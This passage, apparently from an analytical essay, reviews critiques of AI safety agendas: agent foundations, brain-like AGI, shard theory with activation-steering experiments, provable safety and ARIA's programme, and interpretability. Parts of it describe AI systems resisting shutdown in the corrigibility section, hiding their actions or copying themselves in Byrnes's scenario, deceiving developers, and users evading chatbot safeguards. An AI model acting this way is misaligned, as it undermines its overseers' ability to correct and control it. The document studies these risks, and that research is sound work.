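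Ngo leaned towards fitness because every example of intelligence we have, in people, animals and neural networks, is messy. He admitted that messy human brains cope well with many tasks evolution never prepared them for, which is some evidence for the other side.

Ngo later narrowed his claim. Researchers can study how a thing functions, as early physicists did when they related voltage to current, or what it is, as later physicists did when they discovered electrons. Ngo had come to believe that MIRI wanted to know what intelligence is, but he doubted that it should start by asking what happens as intelligence increases without limit. He was unsure that anyone could have discovered evolution by imagining an organism with infinitely many children, and he thought "perfect fitness" might not make sense. He expected researchers to learn more by studying how actual minds work, so brains and neural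 networks would be the natural place to start.

A MIRI researcher objected that Ngo had described a view they did not hold. They thought rationality was probably more like fitness, but pointed out that biologists had still needed a theory of evolution to explain why animals resemble one another. Ngo had also classed logical induction as a study of unlimited intelligence, whereas the researcher saw it as a theory of reasoners with limited computing power. In the researcher's account, MIRI started with idealised rationality and tried to bring it closer to what a physical machine can do.

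Another sceptic in the same discussion was more concerned about precision. Engineers build complicated things in layers, each relying on the one below. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python can ignore the circuits that do the addition, because they almost never go wrong. The sceptic argued that a theory with only rough predictions cannot support many layers, so it can help only with things closely related to it. They expected any theory of rationality to be rough, and MIRI's research was a long way from the systems people were building.

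The sceptic was optimistic about conceptual work on the safety of machine learning, though they acknowledged that it is not precise either. They explained that this work is directly about existing systems, so one layer of imprecise ideas may be enough. They were openly asking more of agent foundations than of its rivals, and their reason is a good one if dangerous systems will closely resemble existing ones. If those systems will be very different, rough ideas about current networks also have to carry over to them, and the sceptic should ask for more precision from machine learning safety work too.

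The MIRI researcher suggested a method from computer security, in which the argument that a system is safe depends on only a few assumptions, each very likely to be true. The sceptic replied that these assumptions would have to be about the system actually built, and doubted that a rough theory could make anyone confident in them.

### The objection from short timelines

Even a good theory won't help if it arrives too late. David Manheim, who defended mathematical safety research in 2023, wrote that Yudkowsky himself had concluded that too little time was left for agent foundations to have much effect. Manheim thought this was premature. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, and he thought regulation and human oversight might keep early AGI in check for a decade or two. After aligning AGI, people would still have to align superintelligence. He also argued that short timelines make every approach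 less likely to succeed.

Short timelines hurt some approaches more than others, though. Suppose a theoretical agenda has a 1% chance of success if AGI comes soon and a 15% chance if it comes late, while an agenda that studies current models has a 10% chance if AGI comes soon and a 20% chance if it comes late. A funder who thinks AGI is equally likely to come soon or late should give the theoretical agenda an 8% chance overall and the other agenda 15%. A funder who is 80% confident that AGI will come soon should give them 3.8% and 12%. The second funder's estimate is less than half the first's for the theoretical agenda but only a fifth lower for the other, even though both funders apply the same rule to both agendas.

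Manheim's case depended heavily on the claim that the methods used on today's models will not control strongly superhuman ones. He said there were strong arguments for this and linked to a paper. A reader who had looked through it asked which section contained the argument, because the quotations they had read contained claims but no reasoning. Manheim declined to summarise it. He said people had been discussing the question for a decade on LessWrong, where he had posted his defence, and that the paper cited many of those discussions. This was a poor answer to a fair question, because the agenda's relevance depends most on the claim the reader was asking about.

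A mathematician who works on other parts of AI safety gave a better answer under the same post. He expects the alignment problem to come in waves, and people will get the chance to deal with each wave only if they have dealt with the one before. The first wave is getting chatbots not to say offensive things. He expects our intuitions to be of little use after the early waves, as happened when physicists began to study very small objects and had to rely on abstract mathematics. He thinks it would be foolish to prepare only for the first few waves. This is a good argument for having some theorists, but a weaker one for their current theories, because physicists could use experiments to check which mathematics was right.

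### Problems that theorists found first

Manheim also argued that many machine-learning researchers were studying problems that foundational research had identified years earlier. Readers asked him for examples. One said people found agent foundations hard to believe in because they could not picture concretely how it would make a big difference. Another thought a few good examples would prove his case. Manheim was surprised that anyone on LessWrong needed them, but offered two. He said much of interpretability addresses worries about future AI systems deceiving people, and that theorists had predicted goal misgeneralisation by studying Goodhart's law.

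Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once somebody tries to maximise it. Goal misgeneralisation happens when a system learns a goal that matched the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. A standard example is the network that went to the corner of the maze after researchers had moved the cheese. The two ideas are related, but the designers of the maze network rewarded the right thing, reaching the cheese, and the network learned to head for the corner as well.

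The reader who had asked about Manheim's first example was still not persuaded. They thought the early work on deception and Goodhart's law was not mathematical, so its success did not show that anyone should pay for more mathematics. Manheim said they were defining mathematics too narrowly and that he did not mind calling the work "foundational conceptual research". Accepting that label weakens his argument, because a good record of conceptual warnings is a reason to fund people who think carefully about future AI, but Open Philanthropy's reviewers in 2016 were mostly reading theorems.

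Corrigibility makes a better test, because MIRI worked on both the concept and the mathematics. A corrigible AI lets people correct it or switch it off. In a 2015 paper, Soares and colleagues analyzed a simple case, an AI with a shutdown button. Suppose the AI expects a score of 10 if it carries on with its task, and a score of 1 if someone presses the button and it shuts down. It will do better by preventing anyone from pressing the button. If its designers raise the score for shutting down to 20, it will do better by getting someone to press it. They could add a correction that makes both outcomes worth 10, so that the AI would gain nothing by interfering, but it would also have no reason to keep the button working or to build one into any new AI it created. Soares and colleagues found no solution that met all their requirements.

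Machine-learning researchers have since tested whether language models interfere with attempts to shut them down, and in some experiments the models did. So theorists had described an important problem years before anyone could observe it in a language model. Their mathematics has been less useful for these models, because it applies to an AI that maximises an explicit utility function, a formula that scores every outcome. Nobody can find such a formula in a language model and adjust it, so developers train the model to accept correction and then test whether it does. Corrigibility supports Manheim's claim that theorists find problems early, but gives much less support to the claim that their theorems help solve them.

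Another defender of agent foundations argued that interpretability researchers need it to know what they are looking for. The defender thought it would be very hard to discover first-order logic, a formal system mathematicians use to write proofs, by examining a mathematician's brain unless one had already invented it some other way. Similarly, a researcher who can see every calculation in a neural network may not recognise a goal or a belief without a good theory of what these are. If so, theory is relevant to today's systems. Researchers could test this by seeing whether an idea from agent foundations helps anyone find structure in a network that others had missed.

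### A separate loop of inquiry

Some researchers reject the idea that each piece of agent foundations work must be justified by its contribution to alignment. One compared the field to climate science. A climate scientist may choose a problem because solving it could help limit climate change, and should keep checking that this is still plausible. From day to day, though, the scientist tries to understand how the climate works, and it would be odd for a climate journal to reject a paper because it did not clearly help reduce the harm. The researcher wanted agent foundations to separate choosing problems from solving them in the same way. It would study questions such as how stable goals are and whether a system can optimise strongly within limits, while other people worked on how to make an AI system's goals match ours.

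Logical induction, MIRI's answer to the problem of logical uncertainty, shows what this arrangement can achieve. It treats the probabilities of unproved mathematical claims as prices in a betting market. Suppose the market keeps charging 20 cents for tickets that each pay a dollar if a particular distant digit of pi is a 7. If about one digit in ten is a 7, a trader who sells these tickets will make an average of 10 cents on each. A logical inductor sets its prices so that no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. It therefore has to lower the price towards 10 cents, even though it cannot calculate the digits in advance.

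By the field's own standards this was a success, because it gave a precise answer to a question that earlier theories of ideal reasoning had left open. The machine-learning researcher whose review helped MIRI win its 2017 grant also admired it. The loop for choosing problems has produced less. The algorithm needs far too much computing power to be practical, and ten years later there is no public sign that any AI company has used it to train or check a model.

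The comparison with climate science also has a weakness. Climate scientists can compare their models with temperature records, so they are likely to notice when a theory is wrong even if they never think about policy. Agent foundations researchers can check their proofs, but a correct proof may still not apply to anything real. The proposal would be reasonable if someone regularly checked the whole agenda against the problem it is meant to help with. Olah's 2021 document did something like this for interpretability.

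A commenter under Manheim's post denied that agent foundations is remote from today's systems, saying it is about real agents, including people, animals, markets and large language models. In their view, researchers have mostly studied ideal agents because the mathematics for realistic ones does not exist yet. If so, theorists have been choosing their problems partly by what they can make progress on, which sounds a lot like the streetlighting that Wentworth alleges in more popular research.

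### Brain-like AGI after language models

Byrnes's work on brain-like AGI is much easier to check against evidence. To support his view that all human desires start in the hypothalamus and brainstem, he cites findings that small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus control aggression and that others control parenting. He also identifies a tradition, which includes the psychologist Steven Pinker, that would reject his claim that the cortex starts out knowing almost nothing. Neuroscientists can therefore find evidence for or against much of what Byrnes says. But his critics ask why evidence from brains matters if AI companies are building something else.

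Byrnes's introductory series, which he revised in 2026, lists several versions of this objection. One is that AGI based on today's methods will arrive so soon that no other research programme has a chance. His main answer is that researchers should prepare for more than one kind of AGI. He thinks the chance that his series will be very relevant is well above 50%. When he has to give a date, he expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, though he admits it could be sooner or later. He calls an AI brain-like if its abilities come from learning methods like the brain's, whether its designers copied those methods or reinvented them. He does not want anyone to build such a system, and compares himself to someone who works on earthquake safety.

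In January 2026, Byrnes explained more fully why he does not count language models as AGI. He thinks people are so impressed by the exam questions these models can answer that they forget what the models cannot do. His example is writing a business plan, founding a company and building it over several years until it earns a billion dollars a year, all without human help. Groups of people can do this, but he says language models fall "wildly, comically short".

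He also argues that the good behaviour of language models is little evidence of how brain-like AGI would behave. In his view, their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitating what people write. This makes them more likely to follow an instruction in the ordinary human way, but it also limits their ability to work out things that people haven't. He thinks brain-like AGI would have neither this limit nor the safety that comes with it.

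When engineers train an AI by reward today and it does the wrong thing, they switch it off, change the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this to keep working and producing impressive demonstrations until an AI is good enough at planning to expect the engineers to step in. It could then hide what it was doing or copy itself elsewhere. If he is right, years of success with weaker systems would be poor evidence that the method is safe.

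As of 2026, language models do a great deal of skilled intellectual work, so a system does not have to learn as a brain does to be very capable. This makes it more likely that the first dangerous AI will be a language model, and a funder should take that into account when judging Byrnes's work. It does not settle whether language models will become AGI in his sense, or whether another design will overtake them. His example of founding a company is also a claim about current models, so a better model could make it out of date.

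Byrnes's argument about imitation is more vulnerable. AI companies now also train language models with reinforcement learning, often on tasks such as programming, where a computer can check the answer. The more of a model's ability comes from this training, the harder it is to maintain that language models are completely different from the reward-driven planners he worries about. But if they are turning into such planners, his research applies to them better than he claims.

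Byrnes has made the same demand of a mainstream agenda, interpretability. Several people told him that it would make brain-like AGI safe. He replied that such an AI would keep learning while it ran, so researchers would have to keep pausing it to examine millions of unlabelled concepts, while a less careful company let its own AI run at full speed. He supports interpretability as one part of a plan, but he doubts that its success on a fixed network would carry over to brain-like AGI, which is the kind of doubt critics usually raise about heterodox work.

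### Shard theory and its first critics

Shard theorists always expected their ideas to apply to neural networks. Introducing an interview with Quintin Pope, Filan (2023) asked whether superhuman AI would pursue one coherent goal or have a "mishmash of contextually activated desires". Shard theory predicts the mishmash, at least at first.

Turner and Pope use the example of a baby who likes juice to explain how such desires could form. The baby grabs some juice, drinks it and gets a reward, which strengthens the habit of grabbing juice whenever it is in view. Later, the baby turns around, sees juice and drinks it, and the reward strengthens the habit of turning around when juice is behind the baby. Over time, these habits connect to the baby's knowledge of the world and begin to look like planning. Other rewards create other shards, such as a wish to be near a friendly adult. Both shards support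 a plan that would lead to both juice and company.

Turner used the theory to sketch how someone might train an AI to care about diamonds. The AI would do a long series of tasks, from walking through mazes to winning games of chess, and find a diamond and receive a reward at the end of each. Soares thought this would fail. Training an AI to be intelligent would also give it many goals unrelated to diamonds, such as understanding the world, and even its interest in diamonds might be an interest in glittering things or in being near diamonds. He worried most about what would happen when the AI became intelligent enough to think about its own conflicting desires. People settle such conflicts unpredictably, and a slight doubt sometimes outweighs a strong desire.

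Turner did not mind if the AI had other desires too. He agreed that it might learn the wrong idea of a diamond, which was one of his main worries, but thought researchers could probably prevent this. On the problem of reflection, he argued that an AI that mainly wanted diamonds would reject any change to its desires that would lead to fewer diamonds. He admitted that this needed much more work, perhaps including a mathematical theory of how competing values form coalitions.

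Soares also complained that Turner's plan would not teach anyone how to aim an ideal mind with unlimited computing power. Machine-learning researchers had criticised Soares's own organisation, MIRI, for studying such minds. Turner thought that reasoning about unlimited minds was a trap. He pointed out that deep learning is a good way to build a vision system, even though nobody can say in advance how the system will work inside.

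### The maze and steering experiments

In 2023, Turner and colleagues published experiments on the maze network, which other researchers had trained. To find out what determined whether the network went to the cheese or the corner, they put it in mazes where the path to the cheese split from the path to the corner. It was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was close to the fork.

They then found eleven channels in the network, or grids of internal numbers, that tracked where the cheese was. By changing these numbers by hand, they could often draw the network towards a place with no cheese, although their control was only partial. They also recorded how the network's activations differed between the same maze with and without cheese. When they subtracted this difference as the network moved through the maze, it behaved much as if it could not see the cheese.

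They used the same idea to steer GPT-2-XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters. In one example, they recorded the model's activations for the word "Love" and for the word "Hate", and added a multiple of the difference while the model was completing a sentence:

new activations = old activations + c × (activations for "Love" − activations for "Hate")

Here c sets the strength of the effect. Without this change, the model tended to complete "I hate you because" with something hostile. With c set to 5, it often wrote something affectionate. Another set of activations made the model talk about weddings. Neither change required further training.

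The maze experiments are good evidence that a trained network can have more than one goal and that circumstances affect which one it pursues, contrary to the idea that training always produces a single goal. But many machine-learning researchers already thought of neural networks as collections of rules of thumb, and they would have expected much the same result. The experiments therefore do little to show that shard theory is better than their view. The language model experiments are even weaker evidence. They show that researchers can change the topic and tone of a model's writing, which might be possible even if the model has nothing like a drive.

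Ngo made this kind of criticism after the maze results had come out. He complained that shard theory was "not a theory, or even a hypothesis", because it mostly restated the assumption that networks are sets of rules of thumb. He thought its supporters were so keen to refute the picture of a perfectly rational agent that they ignored the most interesting question, how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. Another commenter considered shard theory an improvement on earlier ideas but saw the same gap, since it doesn't really explain how simple reflexes become shards that negotiate with one another like little agents.

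Turner agreed there was a substantial gap, but said he had written about the question and was not ignoring it. He told Ngo that he had got stuck and burned out before getting past the "101-level content". Some people had told him that everyone already knew what he was saying, or that they had invented it long ago, but he felt they did not understand it. He also felt that he was failing to communicate his ideas, and he had not yet confirmed some of his basic suspicions about real networks. He got sick of posting and decided to get his results from experiments. He later learned from a community review of 2022 posts that more people had appreciated the theory than he had realised.

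The experiments led other researchers, including some at AI companies, to take up activation steering as a way to study and control language models. But they could use it without having any opinion about shard theory, so its popularity did little to build support for the theory. Turner had met the demand for results on real networks, but the main objection to the theory remained.

In one respect, Turner's position is closer to his critics' than the early arguments suggest. He thinks many kinds of mind made of shards would eventually come to maximise a utility function that they worked out themselves as a compromise between their desires. If so, shard theorists and MIRI partly agree about what a very intelligent AI might become, and disagree more about how it would get there and whether training can influence the result. The maze network is too simple to provide much evidence about this, because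 nobody has shown that it can reflect on its own goals.

### The 2016 forecast in hindsight

In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisers strongly agreed that MIRI's research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. That period ends in 2036, so nobody can fully judge the forecast yet. But deep learning has become the leading route to powerful AI, and agent foundations has contributed little to the methods developers use to make it safe. Fallenstein and Kumar devised a method for checking a new version of a program, but there is no public sign that anyone has used it on a language model. One adviser had expected future AI systems to reason by rules of thumb rather than by proving theorems. Language models can write proofs, but they do not prove that an action is safe before choosing it.

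The forecast therefore looks right about the systems people have built so far, and an adviser who gave agent foundations a low chance of success for this reason had a justified prior. Soares answered at the time that a principled understanding would matter most for superhuman systems, and the success of chatbots does not refute this. Few people have worked on the agenda, so its lack of practical results is weaker evidence than it seems. MIRI's ideas about corrigibility have held up better than one might expect from the forecast, but the advisers were reviewing different papers.

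Richard Ngo, an informed sceptic of agent foundations, has become more sympathetic to it despite the success of deep learning. In 2026, he wrote in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that he had accepted a job doing this kind of research at Resolution, which later withdrew the offer because of his public political opinions. One of the main attractions was that Resolution took seriously the idea that deep, principled theories of intelligence are waiting to be discovered, which is close to the mindset he had criticised in 2018. He also said that his own research had been moving towards more foundational questions than he had expected. His change of mind suggests that someone can watch language models succeed and still think the search for such theories is worthwhile, though it is not evidence that the theories exist.

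## Provable safety: objections, replies and public money

Provable safety is the hardest agenda to reconcile with the complaint that unconventional agendas get a worse hearing. Like agent foundations, it relies on mathematics and has contributed little to the safety of today's chatbots. But the paper that set it out had 17 authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and a British government agency has backed it with £59 million, more than twice the size of UK AISI's Alignment Project fund. Sceptics have still criticised it severely, mostly for promising things that nobody knows how to do.

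### How the guarantee is supposed to work

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) begins with the limits of testing, which can find failures but cannot show that none are left. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper compares AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

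Their alternative is the usual provable safety design of a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Suppose a customer orders a sequence from an AI-controlled DNA machine. The world model describes how molecular structures relate to disease. The specification limits the risk that a sequence could help someone make a pathogen or a toxin. The verifier calculates the highest risk consistent with the world model, and the machine makes the sequence only if that risk is below the limit. If the world model's predictions about a molecule are uncertain, the highest possible risk goes up and the machine does not fill the order. Nobody has to understand the neural network that runs the machine, because the verifier checks only the network's output.

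The guarantee depends on the world model being right. Suppose the verifier proves that a system will stay within its specification for n steps, and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. The chance that the real system stays within its specification is then at least

(1 − ε)^n

If ε is 0.1%, this is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. The proof does not supply ε, so somebody has to estimate it empirically.

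Tegmark and Omohundro, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, had made a much stronger claim a year earlier. Their *Provably safe systems* (2023) argued that building AGI to provably meet human requirements would soon be feasible, and that no other path guarantees safe, controlled AGI. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark says he wants harm to be impossible under the laws of physics, which no AI can break, however intelligent it is. Goldhaber and Omohundro, in *Provably Safe AI*, describe this as one strategy within the broader family of guaranteed safe AI. The 2024 paper also accepts upper limits on the probability of harm, allows that there may be other routes to a guarantee, and recommends funding tests and interpretability as well. Refuting the 2023 claim therefore does not refute the 2024 one.

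### Modelling the physical world

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs are about systems of symbols, not the world. Engineers verified the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved only that bugs in the code would not make it fail. The proofs did not cover a short circuit in the computer or the landing itself. Roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20% of the risk to software. Dickson would not accept the comparison with bridges either, because engineers estimate how likely a bridge is to fail and do not guarantee that it will stand.

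He thinks DNA is far harder. He argues that to predict precisely what a new virus would do to people, researchers would have to simulate the virus and an entire human body over several years. One of the most advanced simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The researchers would also need detailed measurements of a body to start from, but a team at Google had spent years mapping one-millionth of a human brain.

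Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be reliable without being precise. For example, a model can correctly predict that a machine will stay below 50 degrees without giving the exact temperature. Researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it allows for everything that could happen and some things that could not. For a virus, Ammann suggests checking whether any protein it codes for could pair with any protein on the surface of human cells to let the virus in, which would mean modelling a tiny patch of cell membrane instead of a body. If no pair could do this, the virus could not infect anyone. The check would also rule out some useful gene therapies.

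This is a good answer to the argument about simulating whole bodies, which Dalrymple and colleagues had not proposed. But Dickson also mentioned DNA inserted directly into a human cell with a gene-editing tool, and Ammann's check would not catch that. Biologists would also have to show that their model of the proteins never misses a dangerous pair. Refusing every order would be safe but useless, so the machine must be cautious enough for the guarantee to hold while still approving most harmless orders. Nobody has shown that this is possible for DNA, and Ammann says her larger plan for protection against pathogens is too hard for current technology.

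Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing software, makes a more general objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that it matches the world. Ammann replies that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and hers at least makes them explicit so that other people can check them. She would also have a monitor compare the model's predictions with what happens, and switch to a more cautious system if they diverge.

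A sceptic who had attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted liked the idea of monitoring, but thought it would be pointless if anyone really believed they had a guarantee. This overlooks that the guarantee holds only if the model is right, which monitoring helps to check. The objection does work against Tegmark's version, because nobody would need to watch for a harm that was physically impossible.

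### Specifying harm

Even with a perfect world model, a verifier would still need a definition of harm. Dickson's example is a chatbot that might spread misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context, and the chatbot's developers cannot know who will see an answer or what they will do with it. A commenter under *Provably Safe AI*, the essay by Goldhaber and Omohundro, similarly doubted that philosophers understand human values well enough for anyone to formalise social institutions in time.

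Ammann agrees about chatbots and does not think her approach is a promising way to make them safe. She recommends it for systems that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains, where engineers can list the states a system must avoid without defining harm in general. They may not need a complete list. In one design, a powerful AI runs the system while a simpler controller stands by. The verifier checks, only a few steps ahead, that the simpler controller could still bring the system back to safety. If the check shows that this will soon be impossible, the simpler controller takes over.

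This reply answers the objection for power grids by excluding chatbots. But Ammann also says the approach is meant for AI systems that may be able to exploit human psychology. A commenter on her reply asked how anyone could write a sound model of psychology, and how much economically valuable work would be left if such an AI were limited to tasks with provable answers. Ammann's post partly answers this by proposing to require a proof that the AI's solution is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that solution or decline, so it has almost no room to hide a message in its answer. Most practical problems have many acceptable solutions, though, and for these Ammann would accept a limit on how much the AI can choose between them.

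The sceptic from the workshop was frustrated that supporters talked about narrow, well-understood domains when defending the agenda's feasibility, but about AI in general when arguing for its importance. The sceptic acknowledged that different people often made the two arguments. The distinction matters when applying the funding rule. If the narrow version had a 50% chance of success and a value of 1, and the broad version had a 1% chance and a value of 50, each would have an expected value of 0.5. A funder who combined the narrow version's chance of success with the broad version's value would get 25, fifty times too high.

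### The size of the systems

Hatfield-Dodds also points out that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for existing tools to verify. Researchers could simplify the mathematics by treating the parameters as exact real numbers, but computers round numbers, so the proof would be about a different system.

Dalrymple and colleagues can often avoid this problem by verifying the AI's output instead of the AI itself. If the AI writes a program, for example, the verifier can check the program without analysing the AI's billions of parameters. Researchers have already verified some software written by people, including seL4, the core of an operating system. HACMS, an American defence programme, used verified components in real vehicles, including a helicopter that carried a crew. The components withstood sustained attacks by hired experts. But the proofs covered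 the helicopter's software and not its flight, so they do not refute Dickson's claim that nobody has a guarantee about a whole system in the physical world. The proofs also took a great deal of skilled labour, and the effort has grown steeply with the size of the system.

### What the critics wanted to see

Critics of agent foundations mostly questioned its relevance, while critics of provable safety have more often questioned its tractability, since few people doubt that a real guarantee would be valuable. Dickson argued that proofs about drones or DNA machines would be worth so much money that several would already exist if they were remotely practical. The sceptic from the workshop called the agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project. Supporters and sceptics also discussed a bet on whether anyone would have a formally verified design for a mechanical lock by the end of 2026.

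The critics wanted a worked demonstration, not just an argument that one was possible. They also wanted it early, as Dickson published his post in August 2024, three months after the paper. One defender thought "vaporware" was an unfair label for an agenda less than a year old. The defender's reasons were that they knew of no researcher who had promised a significant project in 2024, and that several projects that could serve as tests had just received funding.

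Mainstream methods also rely on unproven claims. Arb Research summarised the case for RLHF and similar methods as a long list of assumptions, including that language models will not learn to deceive people without practice, and that training a model towards what people want will also train it away from what they do not want. Nobody has shown that either assumption would hold for a superhuman system, yet most of the industry funds the work. AI companies have a commercial reason to do so, because these methods already improve their products. Researchers who use them also rarely claim to guarantee anything.

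It is reasonable to demand a demonstration when a claim is as strong as Tegmark and Omohundro's. That demand would be too strict as a condition for funding Dalrymple and colleagues, who wanted money partly to find out whether their approach would work. Open Philanthropy funded interpretability researchers in 2021 without requiring them to show that they could make a superhuman system safe. But neither Dickson nor Hatfield-Dodds was deciding on a grant, and Hatfield-Dodds wanted the field to keep formal verification as one of its approaches.

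Supporters of provable safety have set a strict standard of their own. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that above some level of risk, developers should have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in their system's safety, and that tests alone cannot provide such evidence. No mainstream method meets this standard for a very powerful AI, and neither does theirs yet.

### ARIA's programme

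The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) published its plan for Safeguarded AI in early 2024, without waiting for a demonstration, and put David Dalrymple, the paper's first author, in charge. One of the agenda's leading advocates therefore decided how to spend the money. By contrast, when Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016, its advisers had just published a rival research programme.

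The programme originally had three parts. One would build tools for writing world models and checking proofs, and another would give £18 million to a single nonprofit to train AI systems to use those tools. The third would try the results on real problems. By April 2025, nine teams were working on the third part, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

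ARIA then cancelled the £18 million award shortly before the application deadline and redirected the money to the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. AI companies were advancing faster than he had expected, and he thought their models would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway.

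ARIA also dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It had hoped to show companies a safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. But the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, says that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. Ammann took over from Dalrymple, who became an adviser. In her new plan, also titled *Safeguarded AI* and published in May 2026, she gives a further reason for the change: countries had become less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper.

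The existing projects on physical systems will run to their scheduled end. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of what they do. Ammann wants the programme to produce convincing examples of verified systems and an open-source toolkit for building more by the time it ends in late 2027. In September 2026, ARIA opened a rolling call for teams to write security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams will work in eight-week sprints, and a separate team will attack each system they build.

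ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to its critics. But it has moved most of its new work to software, where Dickson already thought proofs were useful, and away from the physical systems where he wanted to see a proof. The sceptic from the workshop welcomed better software security but did not consider it an AI safety agenda. Another commenter replied that a company's safety measures are of little use if someone steals its model and uses it for something else.

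ARIA did the opposite of what the complaint about a harder standard predicts. It funded provable safety before anyone had demonstrated it, and when it abandoned a plan worth about 30% of the budget, it kept the money in the programme. But ARIA exists to fund work that is unlikely to happen without it, so its funding is weak evidence of how other funders behave. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals had no area for provable safety.

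### Machine-written proofs

Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to make proofs much easier to produce, and AI systems have since become much better at writing them. On miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, AI success rates rose from 26% to 63% in the year before Ammann replied to her critics. In her 2026 plan for ARIA, Ammann wants many AI agents to work in parallel on proofs that could be several orders of magnitude larger than any so far. AI provers can write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

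A small, separate program checks each Lean proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. If AI can also write checkable proofs about software, engineers could verify much larger systems than seL4 without years of specialist labour.

But the checker establishes only that the proof supports the statement, and the statement may not be what anyone wanted. Suppose a programmer asks for a program that sorts a list, and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and an AI could prove that it does. The programmer also needed to specify that the output must contain the same items as the input. The specification for a DNA machine could similarly omit a way of causing disease that nobody had thought of.

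Dickson predicted in 2024 that AI would help with proofs, but saw much less evidence that it would help with models and specifications. Ammann is more optimistic about using AI to draft these and search them for mistakes, though she wants people to audit the results. She now writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions behind them. Mathematics is an unusually favourable case because mathematicians already have exact definitions of what they study.

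Suppose a project needs an adequate world model, an adequate specification and a proof, and the chances of getting them are 20%, 50% and 30%. If these chances are independent, the project has a 3% chance of success. Raising the chance of a proof to 90% would triple this to 9%, but even a guaranteed proof would raise it only to 10%. For a firewall, engineers can describe the software exactly, so the first two chances may be high and easier proofs could make a large difference. For DNA, easier proofs should raise a funder's estimate much less until someone produces a world model that biologists trust.

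## Interpretability: the demand for a theory of impact and the replies

Interpretability is the agenda that funders and colleagues are most likely to have excused from explaining how it would make AI safe. Open Philanthropy made the case for it on applicants' behalf in 2021, and by 2023 many newcomers to alignment were starting with it. But critics did ask interpretability researchers for a theory of impact, and in December 2025 a leading team announced that it had given up on its original plan.

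### Nanda's list of reasons

In early 2022, Neel Nanda was working on interpretability at Anthropic and kept hearing different arguments for how it would reduce the risk from AI. He spent one to three hours writing them down in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022), which has 20 entries. Some are about catching a bad model, for example by checking a finished system for signs that it is deceiving its developers. Others are about regulators, who could write better rules if companies had tools for auditing their models, or about rival companies, which could trust one another more if each could inspect the other's systems.

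Nanda asked a small discussion group to score the arguments out of ten. The top-scoring argument was that looking inside models would speed up other alignment research, followed by auditing for deception. Another entry is the question "do we even need a theory of impact?", with the suggestion that it is hard to imagine a world where understanding how these systems work would not help.

The timing fits the complaint that researchers took up interpretability first and justified it later. The person who selected *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* for wider attention on the Alignment Forum wrote under the post that they had long had a vague sense that interpretability should help, but had "a surprisingly hard time" spelling out how. In the summer of 2023, the organiser of a session at a workshop for AI researchers noticed that many attendees were excited about studying the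 insides of models, and designed an exercise to help them work out what they were aiming for and why. *Impact stories for model internals* (2023) describes the exercise.

However, Nanda was collecting existing arguments. He credited several to Evan Hubinger's earlier summary of Chris Olah's views, and for Open Philanthropy's 2021 call, Olah had written out his own case before anyone received a grant from it. The field therefore had a theory of impact early on, but few people had examined it closely. A list of 20 reasons does little to test that theory, given Ngo's warning that a motivated person can nearly always find a future in which their favourite project helps.

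### Whether other methods do the job better

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught courses on AI safety, went through the list entry by entry in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). He said he deliberately overstated his claims so that readers would dispute particular points. His broadest objection was that some other method works better for almost every purpose on the list.

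In one entry, Nanda wrote that interpretability might help predict what future systems will do. His example was the induction head, a small circuit that helps a model continue a repeated sequence. Models acquire this ability suddenly during training. Segerie pointed out that researchers could see the jump without looking inside the model, by measuring its errors throughout training and testing whether it could copy a random string. By looking inside, they learned only that a certain circuit appeared at the same time. He gave other examples of people learning from a system's behavior. They had found prompts that defeat a chatbot's safeguards without help from interpretability, and Go players study the moves that programs make without interpreting the programs' weights.

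This objection concerns V, the funding rule's term for the value of success at the margin. If a perfect audit were worth 1 and behavioural tests already provided 0.8 of that, interpretability could add at most 0.2. Dewey made the same kind of reduction in 2017, when he halved his estimate for MIRI's research because he expected other work to leave less for it to do. Olah defended interpretability on the grounds that tests catch only the failures somebody has thought of. Interpretability's marginal value therefore depends on how many dangerous failures nobody would otherwise think to test for.

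### Auditing for deception

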